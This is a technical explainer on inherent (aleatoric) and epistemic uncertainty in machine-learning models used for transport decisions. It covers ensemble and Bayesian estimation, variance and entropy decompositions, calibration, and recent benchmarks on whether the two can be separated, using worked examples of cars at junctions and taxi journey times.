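# Inherent and epistemic uncertainty in AI models that support transport decisions

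## What the two kinds of uncertainty are and how a model estimates them

Machine-learning models make many of the predictions that transport decisions now rely on, such as how long a bus will take to reach its next stop or whether the car ahead is about to change lane. These predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. The outcome may vary in ways that the model's inputs cannot predict, which researchers call inherent or aleatoric uncertainty. The model may also have learned too little about the situation, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The total uncertainty of a prediction is its whole spread, which includes both kinds.

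An automated car is approaching a side road hidden by a tall hedge. Its prediction model was trained on thousands of approaches to junctions like this one, and another car emerged in about one in fifty. The car's sensors can't tell whether this approach will be one of those. More recordings would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not help predict what happens this time, so it is sensible to treat the chance of a car emerging as a known risk, slow down enough to stop if one appears, and carry on. If the side road is instead a farm track joining at a sharp angle under a railway bridge, and nothing like it occurs in the training data, the model still has to output a number and may well output 2% again, but that estimate is now based on a loose resemblance to other places. Slowing down is still wise, but it also becomes worthwhile to stop short, ask a person who can judge the layout,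 or record the place for the next round of training. These extra steps would mostly waste time at the familiar junction.

Inherent uncertainty comes from variability in the outcome itself, which more training data of the same kind cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. A tossed coin lands heads or tails, and we cannot determine the next result by studying the coin. Someone who speaks no Swahili and is told that "kichwa" means either "head" or "tail" may also find both answers equally likely, but can find the right one in a dictionary.

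### Where the boundary lies

Engineers who assess the reliability of structures had to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty before most machine-learning researchers took an interest in the distinction. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) gave a definition that depends partly on the modeller's plans. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such way.

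Hüllermeier and Waegeman reach a similar view from machine learning. They describe two classes of object that overlap when a model measures only one feature of each object. In the overlap the model can only give probabilities, however many examples it has seen, so the uncertainty there is inherent. Measuring a second feature may separate the classes completely. The same applies to the hedge. If the local authority mounts a camera on the side road and broadcasts the footage, the model can learn to detect an approaching car whose arrival was previously a matter of chance. But a richer input makes the model harder to fit and requires more data, so the camera lowers inherent uncertainty and, for a while, raises epistemic uncertainty.

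A car waiting behind the hedge can also change its own measurements by creeping forward two metres. Its uncertainty before it moves could be called inherent, because the present view cannot resolve it, or epistemic, because a better view is two metres away. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* discusses the same question for a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions, and finds good arguments for both answers. It also describes a dispute about models that are too simple. A straight-line model of a curved relationship keeps making errors even after unlimited training. Some researchers call those errors aleatoric, because more data will not remove them, and others call them epistemic, because a better model would. Under the definitions used above, they are epistemic.

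The labels can also confuse readers from other fields. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, warn that the usual account can seem reversed to their readers. Machine-learning texts call aleatoric uncertainty "statistical" and irreducible, but in a physics experiment, collecting more data reduces the statistical uncertainty and leaves the systematic uncertainty unchanged. The difference arises because the physicist is estimating an average, which becomes more precise with repeated measurement, while the car has to deal with the next individual event.

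Collecting more of the same data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. All the training records come from one place, where the outcome is a fair coin toss. The prediction concerns another place, where a hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, fixes the outcome. The training records carry no information about the switch, so even a million of them would not make the prediction less uncertain. A single observation at the second place would remove the uncertainty entirely. None of this uncertainty is inherent, because anyone who knew the position of the switch could predict the outcome perfectly. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

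The farm track is close to Young's example. Ten million more kilometres of city driving may not reduce the model's uncertainty about it, while one visit by a survey vehicle may reduce it a great deal. Young also works out that when the relevant place appears occasionally in ordinary data, the number of records needed grows in inverse proportion to its share of the data. If one trip in 100,000 passes such a junction, a log of 10,000 trips will probably not include one that does. Real junctions resemble each other more than Young's two places do, so some knowledge carries over from one to the next, but the training data alone cannot show how much.

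### From one prediction to many

An ordinary neural network for a numerical task turns an input, such as a camera image with a speed reading, into a single number. To express inherent uncertainty, a designer gives the network a second output, so that for each input x it returns a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The variance can then be large for a distant, half-hidden vehicle and small for a near one. Nobody has to label the training examples with their true variances, because the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, does the work. For an example with observed outcome y, the loss is

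(y − μ(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + ½ log σ(x)²

Suppose the network misses an arrival time by 3 seconds. The loss is 4.5 when σ is 1 second, about 1.6 when σ is 3 seconds, and about 2.3 when σ is 10 seconds. The first term penalizes a variance that is small relative to the error, while the logarithm increases with the variance whatever the error. The network therefore minimizes the loss by predicting a spread that matches the errors it tends to make on similar inputs.

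In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the division between inherent and epistemic uncertainty into computer vision. They combined a variance output, which estimates inherent uncertainty, with an estimate of what the network had not learned, which is epistemic uncertainty. Their first example was the fatal crash of May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggested that a system able to assign high uncertainty to such an error might have made a better decision.

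To estimate epistemic uncertainty, a designer needs to know how much the prediction would change under other weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that fit the training data about as well. The variance output alone is not enough because it comes from one set of weights, and on an unfamiliar input it is as much a guess as the mean.

A Bayesian neural network represents uncertainty about its weights by giving each one a probability distribution. This distribution starts as an assumption, called the prior, and the training data narrow it into a posterior. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives a complete network with its own predicted mean and variance. No one can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so every practical version approximates it. Duarte and colleagues add that the prior is hard to justify because people have so little insight into what any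 single weight does.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time and runs the same input many times, so each run uses a slightly different network. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs. Their network took 150 milliseconds to process one image on the hardware of the time, and they reported that 50 runs often made prediction 50 times slower, or about 7.5 seconds an image. A car at 50 km/h travels roughly 100 metres in that time.

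An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights, whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Rudner and Toner (2024) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the members tend to agree on inputs like the training data, because they have all had to fit the same examples, while nothing makes them agree on inputs unlike it. The method often works well in practice, but it requires training several models and carries no guarantee. The members may all give the same wrong answer, which makes the estimated uncertainty misleadingly low. Young's proofs describe training regimes in which the disagreement reflects how the engineers trained the networks and is unrelated to what the networks have not learned. According to Duarte and colleagues, researchers still debate whether dropout and ensembles approximate the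 Bayesian calculation or replace it with something else.

### Splitting the variance

All of these methods leave the designer with a collection of predictions for one input. Call their number M, and let member m predict a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². Write μ̄ for the average of the M means. If all members count equally, the variance of the combined prediction is

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

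where Σ stands for a sum over the members. The first term is the average of the members' variances and estimates inherent uncertainty: the spread that remains, on average, once a particular member is taken at its word. The second is the variance of their means and estimates epistemic uncertainty. The two add up exactly because of a standard identity, the law of total variance, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used to derive the split for Bayesian networks.

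Suppose a car is waiting to cross a main road while a five-member ensemble predicts when an oncoming vehicle will arrive. On a familiar road with erratic traffic, the members predict similar mean arrival times, each with a wide spread. On an unfamiliar road, each member predicts a different mean time with a narrow spread.

| Road | Means (seconds) | Variances (seconds²) | Average variance (inherent) | Variance of means (epistemic) | Total |
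|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, erratic traffic | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 3.0, 3.3, 3.6, 3.9, 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 8, 8, 10, 11, 13 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

On the familiar road, the means average 10 seconds, and their squared distances from 10 are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.4. The means on the unfamiliar road also average 10 seconds, but their squared distances are 4, 4, 0, 1 and 9, which average 3.6. An operator who saw only the combined forecast would read "10 seconds, standard deviation 2 seconds" for both roads.

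Suppose that the waiting car needs 7 seconds to clear the junction. If each member's prediction follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the chance that the other vehicle arrives sooner is about 6% on the familiar road and about 1% on the unfamiliar one. The 1% figure is less trustworthy because it holds only if the true arrival time is close to one of the five predictions. Those predictions range from 8 to 13 seconds, so there is little reason to rule out a sixth member predicting 6 seconds.

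Kendall and Gal found in an experiment that the two terms changed as their definitions imply. They trained a network to estimate distances from single photographs, using a quarter, then half, then all of a set of 400 training images. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the inherent variance stayed near 0.5. When they ran the fully trained network on indoor photographs from another collection, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and its inherent variance barely changed.

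Kendall and Gal's parallel test on street scenes gave a less clear result. The network assigned a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. On indoor images, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its inherent measure, which should not have changed, also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Kendall and Gal nevertheless concluded that inherent uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. Later tests found that the two estimates rise and fall together in many methods, which suggests that the street-scene figures deserved more attention.

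### Splitting the entropy

Variance suits numbers such as arrival times. For a choice among classes, the usual measure of spread is entropy. If a model gives probability p_c to class c, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

with the sum running over the classes and the answer in bits. It is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches 1 bit when two classes have probability 0.5 each. Let pₘ be the list of class probabilities from member m and p̄ the average of those lists. Then

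H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' entropies estimates the inherent part, and the remainder, I, estimates the epistemic part. I is called mutual information, and it measures how much the uncertainty about the class would fall, on average, if we knew which member was right. When all the members give identical probabilities, knowing this would not reduce the uncertainty, so I is zero.

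Four ensemble members classify a figure at the roadside as a pedestrian or a cyclist. At dusk, they give probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 that it is a pedestrian. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.97 bits, which leaves only 0.03 bits of mutual information, because the image is poor and the members all give similarly uncertain predictions. For a rider on an unusual cargo scooter, the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The average and total entropy are the same as before, but each member's own entropy is now only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 are mutual information. A single member would have given 95% to one class or the other without indicating a problem. It cannot output "neither" because, as Rudner and Toner point out, a classifier must divide its probability among the classes it has, whatever appears before the camera.

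Mutual information can assign more epistemic uncertainty to a learner that has ruled out more possibilities. In the coin example, a learner that has narrowed the candidates to two, a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Each candidate's own entropy is zero, so all of that uncertainty counts as epistemic. A learner that considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible also has a total of 1 bit, but only 0.28 bits count as epistemic. ICLR Blogposts reports that Wimmer and colleagues drew up axioms for epistemic uncertainty that reverse this order, with the maximum at complete ignorance and a value near zero for the learner with two candidates left. Mutual information seems more useful for the driving decision, since candidates that contradict each other about a pedestrian are dangerous however few they are. The axioms are better suited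 to judging how much a model has learned.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. The inherent term is meant to measure the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited further data, but the formula uses the average entropy of members trained on the data so far, which can be a poor estimate of it. In the cargo scooter example, the figure of 0.29 bits comes from four networks that have never seen a cargo scooter. After training on a thousand examples, an ensemble might learn that scooter riders and people pushing scooters look alike from this angle, and settle at close to 1 bit of inherent uncertainty. The extra training would then not have brought the improvement implied by the 0.71 bits of mutual information.

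They propose starting with the decision. Someone who specifies the loss from each action under each outcome can work out the best action given current beliefs, and that action's expected loss is the relevant uncertainty. This uncertainty is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a forecast, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic loss common in training classifiers. Neither loss suits a car at a junction, where a needless stop wastes a few seconds and a collision may kill someone. Two decision-makers with the same model can therefore have good reason to measure its uncertainty differently.

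### Calibration and distribution shift

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. To check this, an engineer might collect 200 occasions on which a model gave an 80% chance that a car would stop at a give-way line. If about 160 of the cars stopped, the model is calibrated at that level, but if only 120 did, it is overconfident. For arrival times, the engineer would count how often the true time fell inside the stated interval. Conformal prediction, which builds intervals from a model's errors on held-out data, is designed to make them contain the true time at a chosen rate.

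Calibration is an average, so it can hide errors in the cases that matter most here. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance that a car will stop on each of 200 occasions. At familiar junctions, 156 of 190 cars stop, but at unfamiliar ones only four of ten do. The overall rate matches the prediction of 80%, even though the rate at unfamiliar junctions is 40%. A model can also be calibrated and nearly useless. If cars emerge from hidden side roads on 2% of approaches overall, a model that gives 2% for every such road in the country will pass the check, but it will never identify a junction where the risk is higher, such as the one by the supermarket car park.

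Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a snowy Boston winter. Engineers can prepare for the snow, but they cannot list every change in advance, and a model that is well calibrated in one city may not be in another. The epistemic estimate is especially important here because it should rise under such a shift and so warn that the stated probabilities may no longer be reliable, a warning designers most want for inputs on which they have no test data.

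### What the split is for

According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, Bayesians often argue that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to a person or machine that has to act now on present information, and that only the total should count. This argument is sound for a single forced decision. A 2% chance of a collision should affect that decision in the same way whether it comes from inherent randomness or from the model's lack of knowledge.

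Most transport decisions are repeated, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that epistemic uncertainty can create correlations between events that look independent. A fleet might make 1,000 approaches a day to hidden junctions. If the model is right that a car emerges on 2% of them, the fleet will meet about 20 emerging cars a day and can plan for that. But the 2% may instead average two possibilities that the model cannot tell apart, one in which cars never emerge and one in which they emerge on 4% of approaches. The fleet will then meet either none or about 40 a day. The stated risk of each approach is the same in both cases, but in the second the errors don't cancel out over the day, because all the vehicles run the same model and so make the same mistake.

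When a system can wait, refuse or ask for help instead of acting on its prediction, the distinction between inherent and epistemic uncertainty is meant to guide its choice. If inherent uncertainty is high, the system should accept the risk and manage it with a lower speed, a longer gap or some slack in the timetable, since little else helps unless it can obtain a new measurement. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the prediction itself. A designer can set an uncertainty threshold, which is the level of estimated uncertainty above which the system stops acting on its own prediction. The system then takes a fallback action, a predefined cautious move such as stopping before the junction.

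The system can also ask a person, which helps when the person has knowledge that the model lacks. Someone looking at a camera image of the farm track can probably work out how traffic joins the road from it, even though the model has never encountered one. But someone looking at the car's image of the hedge cannot predict what is coming behind it any better than the car can.

The remaining use of these estimates is to decide which data to collect. Depeweg and colleagues tested this by training a Bayesian network on three small artificial problems, repeatedly adding training examples at the inputs with either the highest epistemic uncertainty or the highest total uncertainty. In two of the problems, selecting by epistemic uncertainty gave clearly better predictions after 150 rounds, because selecting by total uncertainty favoured inputs that were merely noisy. In the third, the two measures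 had similar shapes and performed about equally well. One of the problems simulated a vehicle that returns abruptly to the opposite side of an area when it overshoots one edge. Epistemic uncertainty was highest near that edge, rather than in the corner with the fewest records, because the jump made the motion there harder to learn. A fleet operator could use such an estimate to decide where to send survey vehicles. The recordings would improve the next version of the model, but the car now waiting at the farm track would still have to stop, ask or edge forward.

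## Tests of whether the two estimates can be separated

With real data, nobody knows how much of a model's error was unavoidable, so researchers who want to check the two estimates often generate the data themselves. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, used such a test to argue that the common ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty leave out important parts of it. They drew values of x between 0 and 1 and computed each outcome as

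y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance x⁴. The noise has a standard deviation of x², so it is tiny on the left (0.01 at x = 0.1) and large on the right (1 at x = 1). The curve itself is hard to learn on the left, where it goes through more than seven full waves before x reaches 0.4, and easy on the right, where it slopes gently down. Only about 18% of the points fall below 0.4, so a training set of 100 has roughly 18 points from which to learn all those waves. A method that separated the two kinds of uncertainty would give high epistemic and almost no inherent uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

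The test used an ensemble of ten networks, each with one output for the mean and one for the variance. On the right, the estimates of inherent uncertainty were reasonable and improved with more data. On the left, the networks missed much of the wave pattern and their variance outputs included the resulting errors as noise, so the ensemble greatly overstated the inherent uncertainty. Its epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks made much the same errors. Enlarging the training set from 50 points to 500 lowered the epistemic estimate further but did not correct the overstatement on the left.

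Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, which remains after averaging over many training runs. The ensemble's bias was larger than the spread among its predictions with both 100 and 500 training points. With 100 points, the bias averaged 0.147 over the test points and the epistemic variance averaged 0.007, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 500 points, the bias was 0.100 and the standard deviation was about 0.06.

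### Why a fitted variance absorbs the model's error

The overstatement follows from the loss that trains the variance output. At a given x, let f be the true mean, f̂ the network's predicted mean, σ² the true noise variance and v the variance that the network outputs. The average loss there is

S / (2v) + ½ log v, where S = E[(y − f̂)²]

and E stands for an average over the noise. The derivative with respect to v is zero when v = S, so the best variance to output is the mean squared error of the prediction. Since y = f + ε, this is

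S = E[(f − f̂ + ε)²] = (f − f̂)² + σ²

The cross term disappears because the noise has a mean of zero, so the fitted variance is the true noise variance plus the square of the network's own error. In their main text, Jiménez and colleagues instead add σ² to the mean squared error of the prediction, which counts the noise twice because that error already includes it. Their appendix gives the correct formula.

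Suppose a five-member ensemble predicts how long a taxi takes to drive past a school. At closing time the true average is 14 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, but training has smoothed away this short daily peak, and the members predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 minutes. Each member fits a variance equal to its squared error plus the noise variance, giving 18.64, 17.81, 17.00, 16.21 and 15.44. The inherent estimate is the average of these variances, 17.02, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the predicted means, 0.02. The true noise variance is only 1, and the remaining 16 or so of the inherent estimate comes from a four-minute error that a better model would not make.

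The total of 17.04 is still almost exactly right, since the ensemble's average prediction of 10 minutes has a mean squared error of 17. It would be enough for a dispatcher who only wanted to know how far to trust the forecast. But a dispatcher who looked at the split would conclude that journeys past the school are unpredictable and that neither more training nor asking a driver who knows the street would help.

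The derivation assumes that the variance output can freely match the errors and that errors on the training data resemble those on new data. A network that memorizes its training examples makes very small errors on them, so it may fit a variance that is too low.

### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Bias is only part of what the ensemble missed. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

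| Source | What it is | What common methods capture |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best model of the chosen type cannot represent the true relationship | Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks miss it |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularization pull trained models away from that best model in a consistent direction | Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks miss it |
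| Data uncertainty | Another training set from the same source would have produced a different model | Ordinary ensembles miss it; bootstrap ensembles capture part |
| Procedural uncertainty | Other random starting weights, or another order of examples, would have produced a different model | Ordinary ensembles capture it |
| Distributional uncertainty | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Methods that measure distance from the training data capture some of it |

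Regularization refers to techniques that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Large networks can represent almost any relationship, so Jiménez and colleagues expect their approximation error to vanish and consider estimation bias the more serious omission. One group of methods can detect bias by training a second model to predict the first one's errors, but these methods require building and maintaining that second model.

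The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement does not reflect how their predictions would change with different data. To measure this effect, the researchers generated 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. The variation among networks trained on the same set is procedural uncertainty, and the variation between the sets' average predictions is data uncertainty. The ordinary ensemble's estimate was close to the procedural uncertainty and lower than the two combined. Bootstrap ensembles, which train each member on a random resample of the data, also underestimated the combined uncertainty, because resampling adds no new data.

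Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods they tested fell below this reference, and they advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Their own averages for 100 training points include two exceptions, both approximations to Bayesian networks. The reference variance was 0.041, but the Laplace approximation averaged 4.2 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo averaged 2.1. The researchers attribute these high values to a failure to learn the curve. The advice therefore suits ensembles but not every Bayesian approximation.

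They repeated the exercise with 1.2 million New York taxi trips from 2016, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. To imitate fresh samples, they split the data into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. An ordinary ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave an average epistemic variance of 0.0083, compared with a reference value of about 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. The ensemble's estimate was too low for about 80% of the test trips according to the paper's text, or 70% according to a figure caption.

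The evidence about bias is weaker for the taxi trips than for the artificial curve. On average, the ensemble's estimate of inherent variance was 0.1222, only 0.0004 above the value taken as true. The gap was larger where the model was more often wrong, as the derivation predicts, but it was negligible for a typical trip. However, the "true" value was itself an estimate from five networks trained on the complete data. If those networks all smoothed away the same short peak outside a school, their error would count as noise in both figures and the comparison would not detect it.

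Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested the bias argument on a larger scale. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known families of functions, so they could calculate which functions remained plausible given the training data. They defined the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction as its expected excess error across those functions. For squared errors, this equals the variance of the plausible functions plus the squared distance between the prediction and their average. Most of the 17 methods tracked the variance more closely than the sum, so they missed the bias. Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian processes and variational latent Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. Both are built on Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities directly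 to possible functions.

Wizgall and colleagues' definition also covers predictions that are right by luck. If a model has almost no data about a street and happens to predict its average journey time exactly, its bias there is zero, but the data don't justify confidence in the prediction. The variance of the plausible functions is still large, and so is the uncertainty under this definition.

### The ImageNet benchmark

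In 2024, before these tests, the main evidence that the two estimates were hard to separate came from photographs. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and compared eighteen of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They tested the other method only on CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images, because it had memory and stability problems on ImageNet. They started each time from the same type of pretrained network and repeated the final training with five random seeds.

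Their thirteen tasks included one for each kind of uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed ordinary photographs with artificially corrupted ones and checked whether a method gave the corrupted images higher uncertainty. The corruption was fairly mild but reduced the network's accuracy by 27%. For inherent uncertainty, they used images that several people had labelled and checked whether a method's uncertainty was higher where the people disagreed. Other tasks, such as predicting whether the network's answer was correct, tested total uncertainty.

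Twelve of the methods produced a range of predictions that the entropy formula could split into inherent and epistemic estimates. The researchers ranked the images by each estimate and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On ImageNet the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and on CIFAR-10 eleven of the twelve methods reached at least 0.93. An image with a high inherent estimate almost always also had a high epistemic estimate.

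Some correlation was to be expected, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and the networks therefore know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by correlating human disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates, and found at most 0.45. They attributed the rest to the formulas. But the quality of those epistemic estimates is in doubt, and if they contain a lot of error, the measured correlation will be lower than the true one.

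They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty about the class and the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, allowing for how much these vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement, as one would want from an epistemic estimate. However, it was the only method trained on those corruptions at that severity, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers made the corruption one level stronger.

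In *Position*, a paper about chatbots, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) drew the broader conclusion that inherent and epistemic uncertainty cannot be split exactly. They based this partly on the benchmark, which one of them had helped create. They pointed out that the inherent estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, and that the epistemic estimates were about as good as the inherent ones at predicting human disagreement. They also cited an argument by Hüllermeier and colleagues that a model with high epistemic uncertainty must be unsure how much inherent uncertainty there is.

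The correlations alone do not establish that. They show that one generation of methods failed to separate the estimates on two collections of images, and the pair with a correlation of 0.15 shows that other estimates can behave differently. Kirchhof and colleagues' practical suggestion does not depend on the stronger conclusion. A system that must decide whether to abstain can check how far an input is from the training data, then how uncertain the classifier's prediction is, and abstain if either is too high. Its designer doesn't need to label one check epistemic and the other inherent.

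### Methods that report separation

Several newer methods supply information or training signals that the older ones lacked. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest theoretical result, for models trained on two independent outcomes per input. Suppose that a calibrated model cannot tell two bus stops apart. Buses wait 8 seconds on average at one and 12 at the other, with a noise variance of 1 at both, and each stop supplies half of the records. The model's prediction has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, of which 1 is noise and 4 comes from confusing the stops. Now suppose the model sees the waits in pairs, each pair from the same stop. If one wait in a pair is short, the other tends to be short too. Their covariance, a measure of how strongly they vary together, is 4, which is the part of the variance that a model able to tell the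 stops apart would remove.

Foglia and colleagues prove that this holds for any model that is calibrated at predicting pairs. They also prove that if each input has only one outcome, and the designer duplicates that outcome to make a pair, the covariance is 5 and the model can estimate only the total. Laboratories can repeat a measurement, and Foglia and colleagues used data from wind tunnels, but the same traffic situation rarely occurs twice. Even two buses at the same stop a minute apart are not independent, since a crowd on the pavement may delay both. The method would then count some of the variation in crowds as epistemic.

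Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025), in *HybridFlow*, tried to prevent prediction errors from distorting the noise estimate. They trained one network to learn the full distribution of outcomes for each input, and took the spread of that distribution as the inherent uncertainty. A second network then made the prediction and estimated epistemic uncertainty. When the task was to estimate distances in indoor photographs, the mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.129 for the standard method with a joint loss. The calibration error of the inherent estimate fell from 4.42 to 0.68, while that of the epistemic estimate rose from 2.98 to 4.14. They did not compare the inherent estimates with known noise. The inherent estimate can still be too high with separate training, because the first network's distribution will be too wide wherever it cannot learn a sharp peak in journey times.

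A third approach trains each estimate on its own target. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks in which one set of weights learns to predict reducible errors and another learns to predict how ambiguous the labels are. On five benchmarks, this substantially lowered the correlation between the two estimates. The inherent estimates followed the ambiguity of the labels, and the epistemic ones responded more to prediction errors and to the amount of data. These responses are better evidence of separation than a low correlation alone, but the method needs a measure of ambiguity for its training examples. Disagreement between people who label the same photograph can provide one, but a record of a car at a junction shows only whether it pulled out.

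The study closest to transport concerns pedestrian tracking in video. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) estimated both kinds of uncertainty for every detected pedestrian. The inherent estimate was the Mahalanobis distance. The epistemic estimate was a weighted sum of three measurements: how few similar examples the system had stored, how little those examples varied, and how abruptly the features changed from one layer of the network to the next. Over 21,324 detections in indoor and outdoor scenes, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.048.

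They chose the three weights partly to reduce this correlation, which makes the low value less informative. Across 24 combinations of detector and dataset, the average size of the correlation was 0.23 with equal weights and 0.047 with the tuned weights. Their text gives a range of 0.011 to 0.082, but one table lists values as high as 0.197. All of these are far below the ImageNet figures.

Kumar and colleagues' practical result is more persuasive. They trained a controller to switch between five detectors of different sizes. Its reward encouraged the use of larger detectors when epistemic uncertainty was high and discouraged it when inherent uncertainty was high. They reasoned that a larger model may recognize an unusual pose but cannot detect a person hidden behind a bus. Compared with always running the largest detector, the controller reduced computation by 58.2%, while the overlap between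 predicted and true boxes changed by only 0.4%. A controller given only the total uncertainty reduced computation by 44.6%. The separate estimates clearly provided useful information, but the reduction in computation does not show that either one measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

### What a low correlation can show

A low correlation with an estimate of inherent uncertainty does not show that a second estimate measures epistemic uncertainty, since random numbers would also have almost no correlation with the first. Kumar and colleagues found that their epistemic estimate barely changed with detection quality, while their inherent estimate changed steadily, and they present this as evidence that the two are independent. But a model's lack of knowledge should cause some errors, so this result casts some doubt on whether the first estimate measures epistemic uncertainty. On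 the other hand, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the detectors grew larger, as expected if it reflected their limitations.

The Mahalanobis distance shows how unclear it can be whether an estimate measures inherent or epistemic uncertainty. It was the best epistemic estimate in the ImageNet benchmark, but the tracking study used it as the inherent estimate. Blurred images help explain how this can happen. A heavily blurred picture of a pedestrian has lost information that no amount of training will restore, and it is also unlike most of the pictures the model has seen. A measure of distance from the training data will rise for both reasons. This is also a weakness in the ImageNet benchmark, which used corrupted images to test epistemic uncertainty alone.

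A high correlation between the two estimates does not prove that a method has failed to separate them, either. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true uncertainties may rise and fall together, for instance when a model makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs. Rain at night makes it harder for anyone to tell what a pedestrian will do, and if few training recordings come from rainy nights, a correct method would give high values for both uncertainties.

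A more useful test compares each estimate with what it is supposed to predict. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) treats two estimates as entangled unless the one that theory recommends for a task outperforms the other on that task. For example, the inherent estimate should predict disagreement among annotators better than the epistemic estimate does. Paplhám and colleagues propose testing epistemic estimates against regret, which is a model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. They estimated regret from collections of images that many people had labelled, and compared fourteen methods. Some methods ranked at the top on one task and at the bottom on another, so a method that detects unfamiliar images well may predict avoidable errors poorly. They attribute this to the tasks having different ideal scores. The ideal score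 for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is inside and outside the training conditions, and does not depend on the model's errors.

### Starting from the decision

If the right test depends on the task, a designer might do without the two categories altogether. Bickford Smith and colleagues, who measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the best action, propose doing so. New information is then worth the amount by which it is expected to reduce that loss:

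expected reduction = (loss of the best action now) − (average loss of the best action after the new information)

Suppose a car at a hidden side road can either go or wait. Waiting has a loss of 1, and going has a loss of 0 if the road is clear and 100 if another car emerges. If the chance of a car emerging is 2%, going has an expected loss of 2, so the car should wait, and its uncertainty is the expected loss of waiting, which is 1. Creeping forward to get a clear view would let it go on 98% of occasions and wait on the others, which reduces the expected loss by 0.98, to 0.02. The car should therefore creep forward if the delay and risk of doing so add a loss of less than 0.98.

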